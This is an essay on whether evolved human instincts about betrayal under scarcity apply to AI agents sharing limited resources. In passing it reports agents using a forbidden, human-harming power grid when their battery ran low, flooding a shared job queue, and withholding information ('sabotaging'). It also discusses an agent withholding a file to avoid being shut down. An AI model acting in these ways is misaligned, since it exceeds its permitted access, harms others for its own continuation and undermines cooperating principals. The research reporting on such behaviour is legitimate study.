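# Human instincts about betrayal and the behaviour of AI agents under shared and limited resources

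## The question and the terms it needs

People often expect rivals to betray them, and one explanation is that human trust and suspicion evolved among ancestors who competed for scarce food and territory. Some writers infer that artificial intelligence (AI), which has no such ancestry, should not share this expectation. The inference matters more now that AI agents work in groups. A *language-model agent* is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, repeatedly observes its situation, decides what to do and does it, often with tools such as a web browser. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), an experimental study of such agents, lists budget allocation, shared computing and negotiations over common resources as settings where multiple agents increasingly shape outcomes together.

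What an agent could gain from betrayal depends a good deal on what it shares. Suppose two agents run on a machine with ten free hours of computing time, each has a job that would take eight, and they agree on five hours apiece. An agent that breaks the agreement and runs for eight hours gains three hours and finishes its job, leaving the other agent with two. If instead one agent holds a file the other needs, it can send a copy in an instant and keep the original, so it gains nothing by breaking a promise to send it.

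Both situations have experimental counterparts. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a report from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. They had no other way to coordinate, so they set up background programs that tried to submit their jobs 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117.

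The file case closely resembles the design in *More Capable, Less Cooperative* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026). Ten agents hold different pieces of information and work for twenty rounds on tasks that each require four pieces, most of which other agents hold. A public directory lists who has what, and messages are free. Each agent earns a fixed sum for every task it submits. Sending a piece to another agent improves the recipient's chances of completing a task, and so raises the group's total, but doesn't change the sender's payoff.

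Refusal stops being pointless once somebody ranks the agents. If an operator plans to shut down whichever of two agents finishes fewer tasks, the one with the file gains by withholding it, because its survival depends on its *relative payoff*, its own result minus the other's. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* gives a human example in Enron, which ranked employees against their colleagues and dismissed the lowest, however well they had done in absolute terms. The policy made it risky to share knowledge with a colleague.

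### Two claims

The *origin claim* is that human instincts about trust and betrayal come from competition for scarce resources. The *agent claim* is that AI agents without zero-sum stakes have little reason to defect. A situation is *zero-sum* when whatever one side gains, the other loses.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry (2025) states the origin claim bluntly in *The Selfish Machine*, calling natural selection "a brutally competitive process" that tends to produce selfish and aggressive creatures. The blog post *Fight Zero-Sum Bias* argues that where total wealth did not grow, people got more by taking it from others, so those who sensed a loss behind every gain left more descendants. One reader objected that human ancestors hunted together and lived in groups, which would have been pointless had life been zero-sum.

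That seems right, so the origin claim has to explain trust as well as suspicion. A possible explanation is that when resources are short, people cooperate at whatever scale best secures them, as *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* puts it, and this produces conflict with outsiders. In its strongest form, then, the claim is that competition over scarce resources shaped both whom people rely on and when they expect to be let down.

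Some evidence suggests that people see competition where there is none. Meegan (2010), in *Zero-sum bias*, tested students at a Canadian university that forbids grading on a curve, so one student's A does not reduce anyone else's chance of getting one. The 556 participants saw the grades of nineteen presenters and predicted the twentieth. When most of the nineteen had done well, participants predicted fewer As and Bs, and more Ds and Fs, than a comparison group that saw an even spread of grades, even though the high grades suggested generous marking. Meegan suggests that this habit evolved through competition within groups for limited resources, but adds that the experiments cannot establish this. Students who expect to compete for a few good careers might have learned it instead.

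A mathematical model in *The evolution of zero-sum and positive-sum worldviews* (Gavrilets and Seabright, 2025) raises a theoretical difficulty as well. When individuals in the model meet at random, selection favours whichever belief about the world is more accurate. A bias towards seeing rivalry then spreads only if most encounters really are zero-sum, so past scarcity alone would not be enough to spread it.

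The claim about AI agents starts from the same biology. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American essay, Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argue that AI systems did not evolve by natural selection and so had no need for a survival instinct, and that their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. Boudry and Friederich take up the argument in *The Selfish Machine*, the academic article behind Boudry's essay. They argue against Dan Hendrycks, who expects AI systems to undergo natural selection themselves and to acquire drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources.

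These works mostly concern machines turning on people. In *Machines That Can Think Will Do More Good Than Harm*, the evolutionary biologist Mark Pagel (2015) also considers how machines would treat each other. He describes them as inherently selfless and easy to teach to cooperate, "without fear that some of them will take advantage" of the rest. Driverless cars, for example, could travel nose to tail at high speed and exchange information about conditions ahead. But Pagel says machines might become self-interested if they had to compete for electricity or fuel to survive and could alter their own behaviour.

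The strongest version of the agent claim is that an AI agent has no reason to betray others if it has no inherited appetite for beating them and nothing to gain from betrayal. The agent does not have to be kind. This claim could be false even if the origin claim is true, for instance if language models picked up human suspicion from human writing. Anthropic's report says that models have inherited the content of human social history but do not necessarily carry the disposition it produced, which leaves open what disposition they do have.

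### Cooperation, defection and betrayal

*Cooperation* here means acting so that others or the group gain, whether or not the actor gives anything up. Sending the file and stopping after five hours both count. *Defection* means taking the option that serves oneself at the expense of others in a game or shared task. *Betrayal* is defection against a party that relied on one's cooperation, for instance after a promise or an alliance. The agent that overruns its agreed five hours commits a betrayal. The agents that flooded Anthropic's queue defected, but they had no agreement to break.

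Withholding a free file is harder to classify. The agent gains nothing by it, so strictly it is a failure to cooperate, not a defection. Yadav and colleagues use the word "sabotaging" for agents that withhold useful information at no benefit to themselves. The distinction matters because selfishness doesn't explain this kind of withholding as it does defection.

Betrayal also requires trust. *Effects of sex and sex-related facial traits on trust and trustworthiness* cites a common definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable because one expects well of somebody else. For people, the injury of betrayal goes beyond the material loss. *Beneficial Betrayal Aversion* studies investors who must decide whether to trust another participant, and separates the risk of a low payment from the additional risk of being betrayed. Dislike of being betrayed discourages trust. Yet groups that included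 betrayal-averse people had more reciprocity and more profitable exchange than groups without them, so wariness of betrayal can coexist with cooperation.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of the temptation to defect is the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners in separate cells can each stay silent or confess, and each gets a better deal by confessing whatever the other does, though both would do better if both stayed silent. With points in place of prison terms, where higher is better and the row player's score comes first, the usual version looks like this:

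| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects earns 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Each player therefore does better by defecting, but if both defect, they get 1 each when they could have had 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the general form, which ranks the payoffs from highest to lowest as the temptation to defect alone (5), the reward for mutual cooperation (3), the punishment for mutual defection (1) and the payoff of the lone cooperator (0). Many treatments add that the reward must be at least the average of the highest and lowest payoffs. Here that average is 2.5, so the players cannot beat steady cooperation by taking turns to exploit each other.

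In a *social dilemma*, each of two or more parties does better by defecting, yet all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* uses a group version, the collective-risk dilemma, in which members pay individually to avert a loss that would fall on everyone.

The reasoning requires no instinct or malice, so even a program with no evolutionary history, whose only goal is more points, should defect in a single round. Repeated rounds may change the answer, because players can then reward and punish each other. The game is also not zero-sum, since the two scores add up to 6, 5 or 2 depending on what the players do. The agent claim is therefore false as worded, because a game that is not zero-sum can still reward defection. A narrower claim is defensible, namely that an agent has little reason to defect when it would gain nothing by defecting.

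A second story from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows where that line falls. Bill has a blue cap and wants a red one, and Rose has a red cap and wants a blue one. Both would rather have two caps than one. Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 3. If they swap, each has 3, and if neither gives up a cap, each has 1. If only one gives up a cap, that person has 0 and the other has 4. This is another prisoner's dilemma, with slightly different numbers.

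If Rose and Bill exchange files instead of caps, each keeps the original, so Rose ends up with 4 if Bill sends his file and 1 if he does not, whether or not she sends hers. She no longer gains by defecting, but if she is selfish she has no reason to send her file either. Sharing that takes nothing from the giver is therefore a revealing test, because the payoffs favour neither choice and the agent's behaviour depends on its instructions and any dispositions it has.

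### Shared and limited resources

"Shared" refers to who can use a resource, and "limited" refers to how much of it there is. A resource can be both, such as a battery that four agents draw on, though discussions of this subject sometimes treat the two as opposites, as if agents shared only what was plentiful.

A *rival resource* is one that an agent's use takes away from others, such as food or computing time. Information is usually non-rival. A *common-pool resource* is a rival resource that many can draw on and that may regrow, such as a fishery or a shared energy reserve. *Scarcity* means that total need exceeds what the resource can supply or replace, and abundance is the reverse. Together these give four conditions:

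| Condition | Example | What one agent's use leaves for others | What an agent can gain at others' expense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-rival | A file that anyone can copy | All of it | Nothing, unless rank counts |
| Shared and ample | A computing cluster with idle machines | Less, but still enough | Little while supply lasts |
| Shared and short | One battery that cannot meet every agent's needs | Less than they need | A larger share, at the risk of ruining the pool |
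| Winner-takes-all | One program that each agent must rewrite in a different language | Nothing | The whole prize |

The last example comes from Anthropic's report, in which three agents received incompatible orders about the same piece of software. Even that conflict is not perfectly zero-sum, because if it lasts long enough, it can leave the software useless to everyone.

A resource can also move between rows, because scarcity depends on both need and supply. A pool that is ample for five agents may be short for fifty, and heavy use can exhaust a fishery that was ample the year before. Rules can also make a resource scarce. In Meegan's account, relative grading of the kind common in the United States limits the number of high marks, while the Canadian system does not, even though the students' work could be identical in both.

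### Three parts of the agent claim

"Little reason to defect" runs together three things that an agent might have or lack separately.

One is the absence of a *motive to harm*. An agent that gains nothing from another's loss should not try to cause it. Researchers can test this by giving agents a non-rival or ample resource and checking whether they lie, obstruct or sabotage anyway.

Another term is a positive *disposition to help*, which an agent can lack without being malicious. An entirely indifferent agent would never sabotage a colleague but might never answer one either, so a team of such agents could fail at an easy task. Yadav and colleagues try to supply this disposition by explicitly telling agents to cooperate to maximise the whole system's revenue. Their design therefore tests whether agents act on a stated common goal when their own payoff gives them no incentive to.

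The remaining part is *stability when supply falls*. Good conduct in the top two rows of the table is weak evidence of good conduct in the bottom two, where agents start to gain from defecting. In *Survival at Any Cost* (2025), agents share a battery and can also tap a forbidden power grid, which gives them energy but harms humans. In one run, three of the four agents responded to an empty battery by trying to negotiate. In the low-resource scenario, one agent moved to the grid while two units were still left, and the others soon followed. To test stability properly, an experimenter has to keep the agents and the rules fixed and change only the supply.

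Many such experiments use *self-play*, in which all the agents are copies of the same model. Yadav and colleagues' experiment does this with ten agents in each run. Copies tend to act alike. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a branch of their shared code the same name. This makes it hard to tell why a group of copies cooperates. As *Cooperation Without Adaptation* points out, an agent that weighs the stakes before each decision can produce the same pattern of play as one that follows a fixed rule when all its partners are copies of itself. That study therefore also places models with scripted partners whose behaviour makes every contribution a loss. An agent that adapts to its circumstances should then stop contributing, while one that follows a fixed rule should continue.

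## Evolutionary explanations of human trust and betrayal

Natural selection spreads inherited traits whose carriers leave more surviving offspring than others. An animal that gives food away has less for its own young, so biologists long struggled to explain why helping is so common. Since the 1960s they have worked out several conditions under which helping can spread, and some of these also explain why a helper should watch for cheats. The origin claim is that human instincts about trust and betrayal come from competition for scarce resources. A test of that claim has to start from these explanations, because most of them do not require scarcity.

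### How helping can evolve

The biologist W. D. Hamilton gave one answer in 1964. Relatives share genes, so a gene that makes its carrier help relatives can spread through the copies those relatives carry. Hamilton's rule states that selection favours helping when *r* × *b* > *c*. Here *c* is the number of surviving offspring the helper loses by helping, *b* is the number the recipient gains, and *r* is their relatedness, which is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. If giving up a meal has *c* = 1 and *b* = 3, selection favours feeding a full sibling (*r* × *b* = 1.5) but not a first cousin (*r* × *b* = 0.375). If the giver has just eaten and *c* is only 0.2, selection favours feeding the cousin too.

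People also help non-relatives. In 1971 Robert Trivers proposed what biologists now call *direct reciprocity*, in which one individual helps another and gets help back later. According to *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, this works when the giver loses little, the receiver gains a lot, and the two are likely to meet again. They must also trust each other, because either could accept help and never return it.

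The donation game, a simple prisoner's dilemma set out in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, shows how likely another meeting must be for reciprocity to do better than constant defection. In each round, a player can give up *c* so that the other player gains *b*. Suppose *c* is 1, *b* is 3, and *w* is the chance that each round leads to another. Two players who keep helping each other each earn 2 per round, over an average of 1/(1 − *w*) rounds. A player who always defects gains 3 from a reciprocating partner in the first round and nothing after that. Reciprocity therefore does better when 2/(1 − *w*) is more than 3, so *w* must exceed 1/3. In general, *w* must exceed *c*/*b*.

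That condition determines when reciprocity can survive among defectors, but it doesn't explain how reciprocity could begin. A lone reciprocator in a population of defectors loses 1 at every first meeting and never gets anything back. But if *w* is 0.9, reciprocators outperform defectors once they make up about 6% of the population, so a cluster of relatives who already help each other might be enough for reciprocity to begin.

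Trivers inferred from the theory that liking and gratitude keep a beneficial exchange going, anger deters cheats, and guilt leads a cheat to make amends. He thought trust and suspicion regulate how far people expose themselves to cheating.

In *indirect reciprocity*, the return for helping someone comes from third parties, who help people with a good reputation. This requires people to observe and judge one another. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (Schmid, Shati and colleagues, 2021) explains that when information is private or unreliable, people who apply the same norm may still disagree about someone's reputation, and cooperation can break down. For example, if I refuse to help a man because I think he is a cheat, someone who thinks well of him may decide that I am the cheat.

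*Partner choice* adds another penalty for betrayal. Where people can pick whom they hunt or trade with, a known cheat loses future partners as well as the present one, and reliable people end up working with each other. The penalty is only as large as the value of those other partners, so it does little to deter betrayal where nobody has an alternative.

### Detecting cheats

If reciprocity shaped the human mind, people should be good at noticing when someone takes a benefit without giving anything in return. Leda Cosmides (1989) tested this in *The logic of social exchange* with a reasoning puzzle called the Wason selection task. In the abstract version, participants see four cards showing D, F, 3 and 7, and are told that if a card has D on one side, it has 3 on the other. They must choose which cards to turn over to check this rule. The answer is D and 7, since only a D paired with something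 other than 3 would break it. Usually fewer than a quarter of people get this right.

Cosmides told participants a story about an invented culture that prizes cassava root and has a rule that a man who eats it must have a tattoo on his face. Each of the four cards now described a man by what he ate or whether he had a tattoo. About three-quarters of participants correctly chose the man eating cassava and the man without a tattoo.

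Results for the reversed rule, that if a man has a tattoo then he eats cassava, are more informative. Testing this rule requires checking the man with the tattoo and the man eating something else, but most participants still picked the cassava eater and the man without a tattoo. This is logically wrong, but it would catch somebody taking cassava without having earned it. Cosmides and John Tooby concluded that people evolved a specialised ability to detect cheats.

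Critics offered more general explanations. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak argued that people learn to reason about permissions of all kinds, including ones that involve no exchange. People also reason well about safety rules, such as wearing gloves to clean up blood, which involve no cheating. Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto showed in 1995 that people do better on ordinary rules when the wording draws attention to the case that would break them. Valerie Stone and colleagues (2002) defended the idea of a specialised ability, reporting that a patient with damage to the limbic system, a set of brain structures involved in emotion, reasoned much worse about social exchange than about safety rules.

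The patient is decent evidence that the two kinds of reasoning can be separate in an adult brain, though one case can't show whether evolution or experience separated them. The selection task also doesn't account for scarcity, because someone who takes a benefit without meeting its condition is a cheat whether the benefit is rare or plentiful.

### The cost of being betrayed

Suspicion may also rest on a dislike of betrayal itself. In *Trust, risk and betrayal*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) aimed to separate this dislike from ordinary caution about money. In their trust game, the first player could either choose a sure $10 for each player or let the second player decide the outcome. The second player could then give both players $15, or take $22 and leave the first player $8.

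The first players stated the lowest share of trustworthy partners at which they would take the risk. If the true share in their session reached that figure, they played with the partner they had drawn. Otherwise, they received the sure $10. Someone who cared only about average winnings would have stated about 29%, the share at which a gamble between $8 and $15 averages $10.

Other participants faced the same payments, but a lottery replaced the second player's decision. In one version a passive second person still received the matching payment, and in another there was no second person.

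| What decided the outcome | Second person paid? | First players | Average lowest acceptable chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | Yes | 31 | 54% |
| A lottery | Yes | 29 | 32% |
| A lottery | No | 25 | 37% |

The players asked for much better odds when another person decided the outcome than when a lottery did. Envy of a partner who gets $22 does not explain the difference, since the passive recipient in the lottery could get $22 too. The size of the gap suggests that, for a player with these average answers who values each dollar equally, being betrayed would be about as bad as losing $3.35 on top of the money actually lost.

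*Betrayal aversion* (Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, 2008) followed up the American results by adding Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland and Turkey, for a total of 833 participants. On average, people wanted odds 15 percentage points better to trust a person than to enter a lottery. The gap was in the same direction in all six countries, ranging from 8 points in Brazil to 25 in Oman, but the gaps in Brazil and China were small enough to be due to chance.

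Later work has cast doubt on the finding. Participants in these experiments did not know how many partners were trustworthy when they gave their answers. Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020), in *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion*, show that attitudes to unknown probabilities could produce the same gap in people with no dislike of betrayal. When they controlled for those attitudes in their own experiment, they found no betrayal aversion. They did find that people responded less to differences in the odds when the outcome depended on a partner's trustworthiness than when it depended on chance. People who respond this way would rather bet on chance when a good outcome is likely, and on a person when it is unlikely.

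In two laboratory studies with 841 participants, Fetchenhauer, Lang and colleagues (2020) matched the perceived odds of a trust game and a lottery, and participants risked money more readily on a person than on the lottery. The explanation favoured in the paper, *Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?*, is that people feel uneasy about showing distrust to a stranger, even when they privately expect to be let down. *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness* (2012) had found the same preference for the trust game when the chance of getting money back was 46%.

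Some studies still find that people are less willing to take a risk when the outcome depends on another person. *Trust Games and Beyond*, a review, describes an experiment in which participants took the risk 63% of the time with a computer and 49% with a person, although a real person collected the money in both cases. Men accounted for the difference. *Betrayal is worse than loss during cooperation* (Tang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 42 participants analysed took fewer risks when a partner could pocket half their stake than in a gamble at the same odds. However, the gamble involved no second person, so participants may have been more cautious with a partner partly because they disliked seeing someone else profit from their loss.

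Many people probably mind betrayal itself as well as the loss it causes, but whether researchers find that this makes people less trusting seems to depend a lot on how they ask. These experiments cannot show that reluctance to trust strangers is universal, and none of them tests where the reluctance comes from.

### The zero-sum bias

Meegan's students expected worse grades after a run of good ones, a habit they may have inherited from ancestors who competed for limited resources within their groups. *Folk-economic beliefs* (Pascal Boyer and Michael Bang Petersen, 2018) starts from a different problem our ancestors faced, which was keeping track of alliances.

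Boyer and Petersen want to explain why many people without economic training believe, for instance, that another country's profit from trade must be their own country's loss. People understand that two neighbours who swap goods can both benefit. But Boyer and Petersen argue that news about trade between nations prompts people to think as they would about rival coalitions. In a conflict between coalitions, a rival that grows stronger is a threat even if one's own side has grown too, so its gain feels like a loss.

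The two proposals predict different triggers for the bias. If Meegan is right, signs of a limited supply should trigger it, even among classmates. Boyer and Petersen's account requires some sign of rivalry between groups, which the grading experiments did not obviously contain. Each proposal may explain different cases. Neither rules out that people learn the bias, since politicians and newspapers often describe trade as a contest, and schools often do ration high marks.

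### Does scarcity favour suspicion?

The best theoretical argument for the origin claim is that selection favours animals that raise more young than their competitors. An animal can therefore benefit as much from a rival's failure as from its own success.

Whether evolution favours harming or helping another animal depends on how many animals are competing. Suppose there are only two, and each would raise ten young. If one gives up one of its own young to destroy four of the other's, it raises nine out of fifteen instead of ten out of twenty, and its share rises from 50% to 60%. In a population of a thousand such animals, the same act lowers the attacker's share, because it loses a tenth of its own young and removes only four of the other 9,990. If two animals help each other to raise twelve young each instead of ten, neither gains on the other, but in the larger population both gain on the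 remaining 998.

In a mathematical model by Peter Taylor (1992), local competition exactly cancels the advantage of living among kin. Animals that stay near their birthplace live among relatives, which on its own would favour helping neighbours under Hamilton's rule. But Taylor's population is divided into patches, each with a fixed number of breeding places. If a patch has room for ten breeders and an animal helps a sister to raise two more daughters, those daughters compete for the same ten places with other local young, who are also the helper's relatives.

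So a fixed supply of something essential can remove a reason to help. This depends on the supply staying fixed. Helping can spread if a successful patch can grow, or if its members can leave together and found new ones. The result also explains only why neighbours might not help each other, and does not explain why anyone would expect betrayal.

Other evidence suggests that hardship can favour cooperation. In *Two Key Steps in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* (2012), Michael Tomasello and colleagues propose that early humans reached a point where they could no longer get enough food alone and had to forage together. Under this *interdependence hypothesis*, each forager had a stake in the others' survival, since a dead or resentful partner would not help with the next hunt. The biologist Gilbert Roberts had earlier written this as a version of Hamilton's rule that replaces relatedness with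 the helper's stake in the recipient. If a hunter recovers 0.4 of whatever a partner gains, then giving up 1 unit to help the partner gain 3 returns 1.2, a net gain of 0.2.

Later, on this hypothesis, groups grew larger and competed with one another, and people extended their loyalty to everyone who shared their customs. Tomasello and colleagues cite experiments in which three-year-olds divided rewards more equally when they had worked together to get them than when they had found them without working together. Chimpanzees showed no such difference. This is consistent with human ancestors having lived by foraging together, though the children may have learned some of this behaviour by age three.

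The interdependence hypothesis does not fully support either side of the argument about scarcity. According to the hypothesis, a shortage of food that one person could get alone shaped human instincts, but it did so by making people concerned for their partners.

Hunter-gatherers can reduce their risk of going hungry by sharing food. A hunter who brings home meat one day in four has a 42% chance of bringing home none over a given three days. If four such hunters pool their catch and their luck is independent, the chance that they all go without meat for those three days is 3%. The anthropologist Bruce Winterhalder's simulations suggest that sharing can greatly reduce the risk of a shortfall even in small groups, and that it does so more than eating a wider range of foods. Vampire bats face a harsher version of this problem because they starve after about 70 hours without blood. Bats that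 have fed regurgitate some blood for those that have not.

Pooling food only helps against shortages that strike people at different times. If a drought leaves everyone without food at once, there is nothing to pool. The sociologist Saul Feinman therefore expected people to share more as food becomes less predictable, but to restrict their help to relatives and people who have reliably returned it as food becomes scarcer overall.

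Sharing need not involve trust. Nicholas Blurton Jones explained much of it as *tolerated theft*. A hunter with a large carcass soon has more meat than he can use, while a hungry latecomer will fight hard for a piece, so defending the surplus is not worth the effort. Among the Meriam people of the Torres Strait, turtle hunters give the whole catch to the family holding a feast and get no meat in return. Some anthropologists think they hunt to display their skill. Sharing would be useful as insurance, but people may share for these other reasons instead.

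Ecologists have a broader version of the idea that hardship favours mutual help. The *stress gradient hypothesis*, which Mark Bertness and Ragan Callaway proposed in 1994, predicts that organisms mostly compete in mild conditions and more often benefit one another in harsh ones. Callaway and colleagues tested it in 2002 by removing the neighbours of alpine plants at sites around the world. The plants generally did better without neighbours low on the mountains, but generally did worse without them near the top, since neighbours there shelter each other from wind and cold.

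I would not lean heavily on this hypothesis to explain human instincts, because a plant that shelters another takes no risk on it and cannot be betrayed. The hypothesis also has mixed support in deserts, where the hardship is a shortage of water that both plants need. Shelter from the wind is close to non-rival, since one plant's protection takes little from another's. Water is a rival resource, so competition from neighbours may still be the worst problem for plants on dry ground.

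### Generosity towards strangers

Reciprocity does not easily explain kindness that nobody will repay. *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* gives the example of tipping in a restaurant abroad that one will never visit again. People are also often generous in anonymous laboratory games, even when they play only once. This generosity would be odd if evolution had made us mainly suspicious.

*Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity in one-shot encounters* (Delton, Krasnow et al., 2011) argues that this generosity is a by-product of reciprocity among people who cannot be sure whether they will meet again. Helping a stranger who never returns wastes one favour, but refusing to help a future partner may mean losing years of exchange.

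The simulation ran 500 agents for 10,000 generations. In each generation, the agents formed pairs. Half the pairs met once and half met repeatedly, and each agent received an unreliable clue about which kind of pair it was in. The agents drew the best possible conclusion from the clue. Each agent inherited a probability of cooperating when it believed its pair would meet only once, and this probability started near zero. Agents that earned more left more offspring.

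When *b* was three times *c*, an agent that believed a meeting was one-off had a 16% chance of being wrong. Even so, agents evolved to cooperate in 96% of the meetings they believed were one-off when repeated pairs met ten times on average, and in 87% when repeated pairs met five times on average.

Defecting against a willing partner gains 1 if the pair meets only once. If they would have met ten times, defecting earns 3 but forfeits the 20 that cooperation would have brought, a loss of 17. An 84% chance of gaining 1 gives an expected gain of 0.84, and a 16% chance of losing 17 gives an expected loss of 2.72. The agent therefore does better to cooperate, even though it will probably never see its partner again.

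That calculation depends on one defection ending the relationship. The agents could only defect every time or play *tit for tat*, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. Zefferman (2013), in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, reran the model with more strategies. One defects in the first round, cooperates in the second and keeps cooperating until the partner defects. Another forgives a single defection. When these two meet, the first agent exploits the second once and still benefits from the long exchange, so treating a stranger badly becomes much less risky. Cooperation in single meetings fell well below its starting level under all 750 combinations of settings, and under most of them it nearly disappeared.

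Zefferman also analysed the case in which agents get no clue. If *P* is the share of meetings that are single, tit for tat resists permanent defectors when *c*/*b* < *w*(1 − *P*)/(1 − *wP*), which reduces to the earlier condition, *w* > *c*/*b*, when *P* is zero. The new condition held for about 85% of the 250 combinations Zefferman checked. The figure fell to 64% when the defectors could repent after the first round, and to zero with the forgiving strategy and the more careful repentant one.

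In reply, Delton and Krasnow (2014) say that explaining kindness in brief encounters does not require such complexity. You may never see the man at the airport again, but being decent to him takes little effort, and failing to be decent could do you a lot of harm. Zimmermann and Efferson make a different objection, that the original model gives no reason to think people have a built-in bias towards cooperating, because its agents behave as unbiased, rational agents would. They also object that the agents cannot change their behaviour when they learn how long a relationship will last.

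Zefferman believes that repeated dealings can settle into many different patterns, some cooperative and some not, and that people evolved to learn whichever pattern prevails around them. Competition between groups could then favour the more cooperative patterns. However, *Super-additive cooperation* reports that neither repeated dealings nor competition between groups alone is reliably enough to produce cooperation when people can vary how much they help.

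I think the simulations show that a readiness to trust strangers can evolve by the same process that produces wariness of cheats, but not that it had to evolve. Trust is as much an evolved response as suspicion, whether people inherit a tendency to be generous by default or a talent for picking up local expectations.

### Isolating scarcity as the cause

None of these models of reciprocity contains a food supply. Scarcity could enter them only by changing *b*, *c* or *w*, and it can push these in different directions. Hunger makes a meal worth more to whoever receives it, but also makes it more costly to give up if the giver is hungry too. The following numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on who goes short:

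| Who is short of food | Cost of giving (*c*) | Benefit of receiving (*b*) | Chance of meeting again must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| Only the recipient | 0.5 | 5 | 10% |
| Both | 4 | 5 | 80% |

Reciprocity is easiest when shortages affect one person at a time. It is harder when everyone has plenty, because well-fed people have little need of each other, and hardest when everyone is short at once. A famine may also kill or scatter partners, which lowers the chance of meeting again just when reciprocity depends on that chance being high. Scarcity alone therefore doesn't predict whether selection will favour trust or suspicion.

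To show that scarcity was the cause, researchers would need to compare populations that differed in their food supply over many generations but were otherwise alike. Human history provides no such comparison. Bones and tools can reveal a period of hunger, but they provide little evidence of who expected betrayal from whom, and living hunter-gatherers differ in far more than their food supply. Experiments can measure how people respond to scarcity today, but they cannot show how that response arose. Even a proven account of the human case would not settle whether selection acts on AI systems.

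The evolutionary evidence is much better at explaining why an instinct might exist than at identifying the conditions that produced it. Wariness of cheats would be equally expected whether human ancestors fought over too little food or ate well, lived for decades among the same few people, and sometimes did favours that were never returned.

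## How scarcity affects cooperation among people

Researchers study scarcity by creating a shortage or finding communities that already face one, then observing how people treat each other. In this research, "scarcity" can mean that a person is poor, that a group shares a supply that is running low, or that people are ranked against each other. One can occur without the others, as when poor neighbours have nothing to compete for or well-off students compete hard for a few prizes.

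### Being short of something

Experiments on scarcity give conflicting results. In *Why scarcity can both increase and decrease prosocial behaviour*, Civai, Elbaek and Capraro (2024) argue that people who lack something keep thinking about it, and that this worry makes them rely more on habit, emotion and what they expect of others. Those habits and expectations can favour either generosity or selfishness, depending largely on whether cooperating would help people get back what they lack.

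One of Civai and colleagues' examples is *How perceived scarcity predicted cooperation during early pandemic lockdown*, in which participants could give up slots of free time outside to shorten the lockdown for everyone. People who mainly missed company gave up more time, and people who mainly missed their freedom gave up less. Civai and colleagues reason that cooperating could bring back company but not freedom, which is doubtful, since ending a lockdown early would restore both. The study found no clear effect of material shortage. Because it measured feelings of deprivation rather than inducing them, sociable people may have both missed company more and cooperated more.

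Other experimenters induce a feeling of scarcity in participants. In one experiment described by Kellogg Insight (2014), participants who had just written about a time when resources were scarce were more likely than others to allocate money to themselves rather than to a stranger. Another experiment in the same series found that thinking about scarcity could make people more generous.

People's beliefs about others may explain some of this. *Scarcity and Cooperation* (2025) used a public goods game, in which each player chooses how much money to put into a fund that benefits the whole group. A scarcity mindset raised contributions, but only when the prevailing norm favoured contributing. Civai and colleagues report that empathy also matters, because scarcity reduces sharing less among people who are good at seeing another person's point of view.

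Shortage often makes people favour their own group. People who feel short of money prefer local charities to international ones. But Thai rice farmers favoured their own group more after the harvest than before it, and Guatemalan coffee farmers did so more during the harvest than before. In the lean season, Afghan farmers were less likely to punish players who had divided money unfairly. Civai and colleagues suggest that in close communities, where everyone faces the same hard months, people share and forgive because they expect the same in return.

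People may be lenient simply because punishing somebody in these games usually costs money. *When resources run short* reports two experiments in which people who were made to feel short of money spent less on punishing unfairness, and the effect was still there two months later. If people let cheats off to save money rather than out of mercy, scarcity could make them look kinder while weakening the enforcement that keeps cooperation going.

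### Living with scarcity in Namibia

In *Resource scarcity and antisocial behavior*, Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann (2014) studied people who had lived with poor land for decades, rather than through a lean season of a few months. They compared livestock herders in two parts of southern Namibia who share a language, religion and ethnicity and graze their animals on common land. Satellite data showed that one area produced 400 to 800 kilograms of plant matter per hectare in an average season, and the other less than 100. Population density was almost the same in both.

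The 120 herders played a game that economists call *joy of destruction*. Two anonymous players each had 10 Namibian dollars, about a quarter of a day's wage, and each could pay one dollar to destroy five of the other's. If only one player did this, that player finished with nine dollars and the other with five. Destroying money always made the player poorer, so the only reasons to do it were to hurt the other player, stay ahead of them or retaliate for an attack the player expected.

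In the dry area, 24 of 60 herders (40%) destroyed money, compared with 14 of 60 (23%) in the greener one. The rate was about 1.7 times as high in the dry area, a little less than the "twice" in the paper's abstract. This simple comparison is not very strong statistically. The reported probability of a gap this large arising by chance is 4% if only gaps in the predicted direction count, and about 8% if gaps in both directions do. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for herd size, beliefs and other characteristics.

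The herders also said whether they expected the other player to destroy their money. Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann (2013), in *Resource Scarcity, Spite and Cooperation*, an earlier version of the paper, give percentages from which one can work out the number of people in each group:

| | Dry area | Greener area |
|---|---|---|
| Expected to lose money | 15 of 60 | 16 of 60 |
| Of these, destroyed money | 14 (93%) | 11 (69%) |
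| Did not expect to lose money | 45 of 60 | 44 of 60 |
| Of these, destroyed money | 10 (22%) | 3 (7%) |

Herders in the dry area were more willing than the others to do harm, whether or not they expected to be harmed themselves, but they were no more suspicious. The numbers are small, but they are some evidence against the simple idea that people who live with scarcity come to expect betrayal more often.

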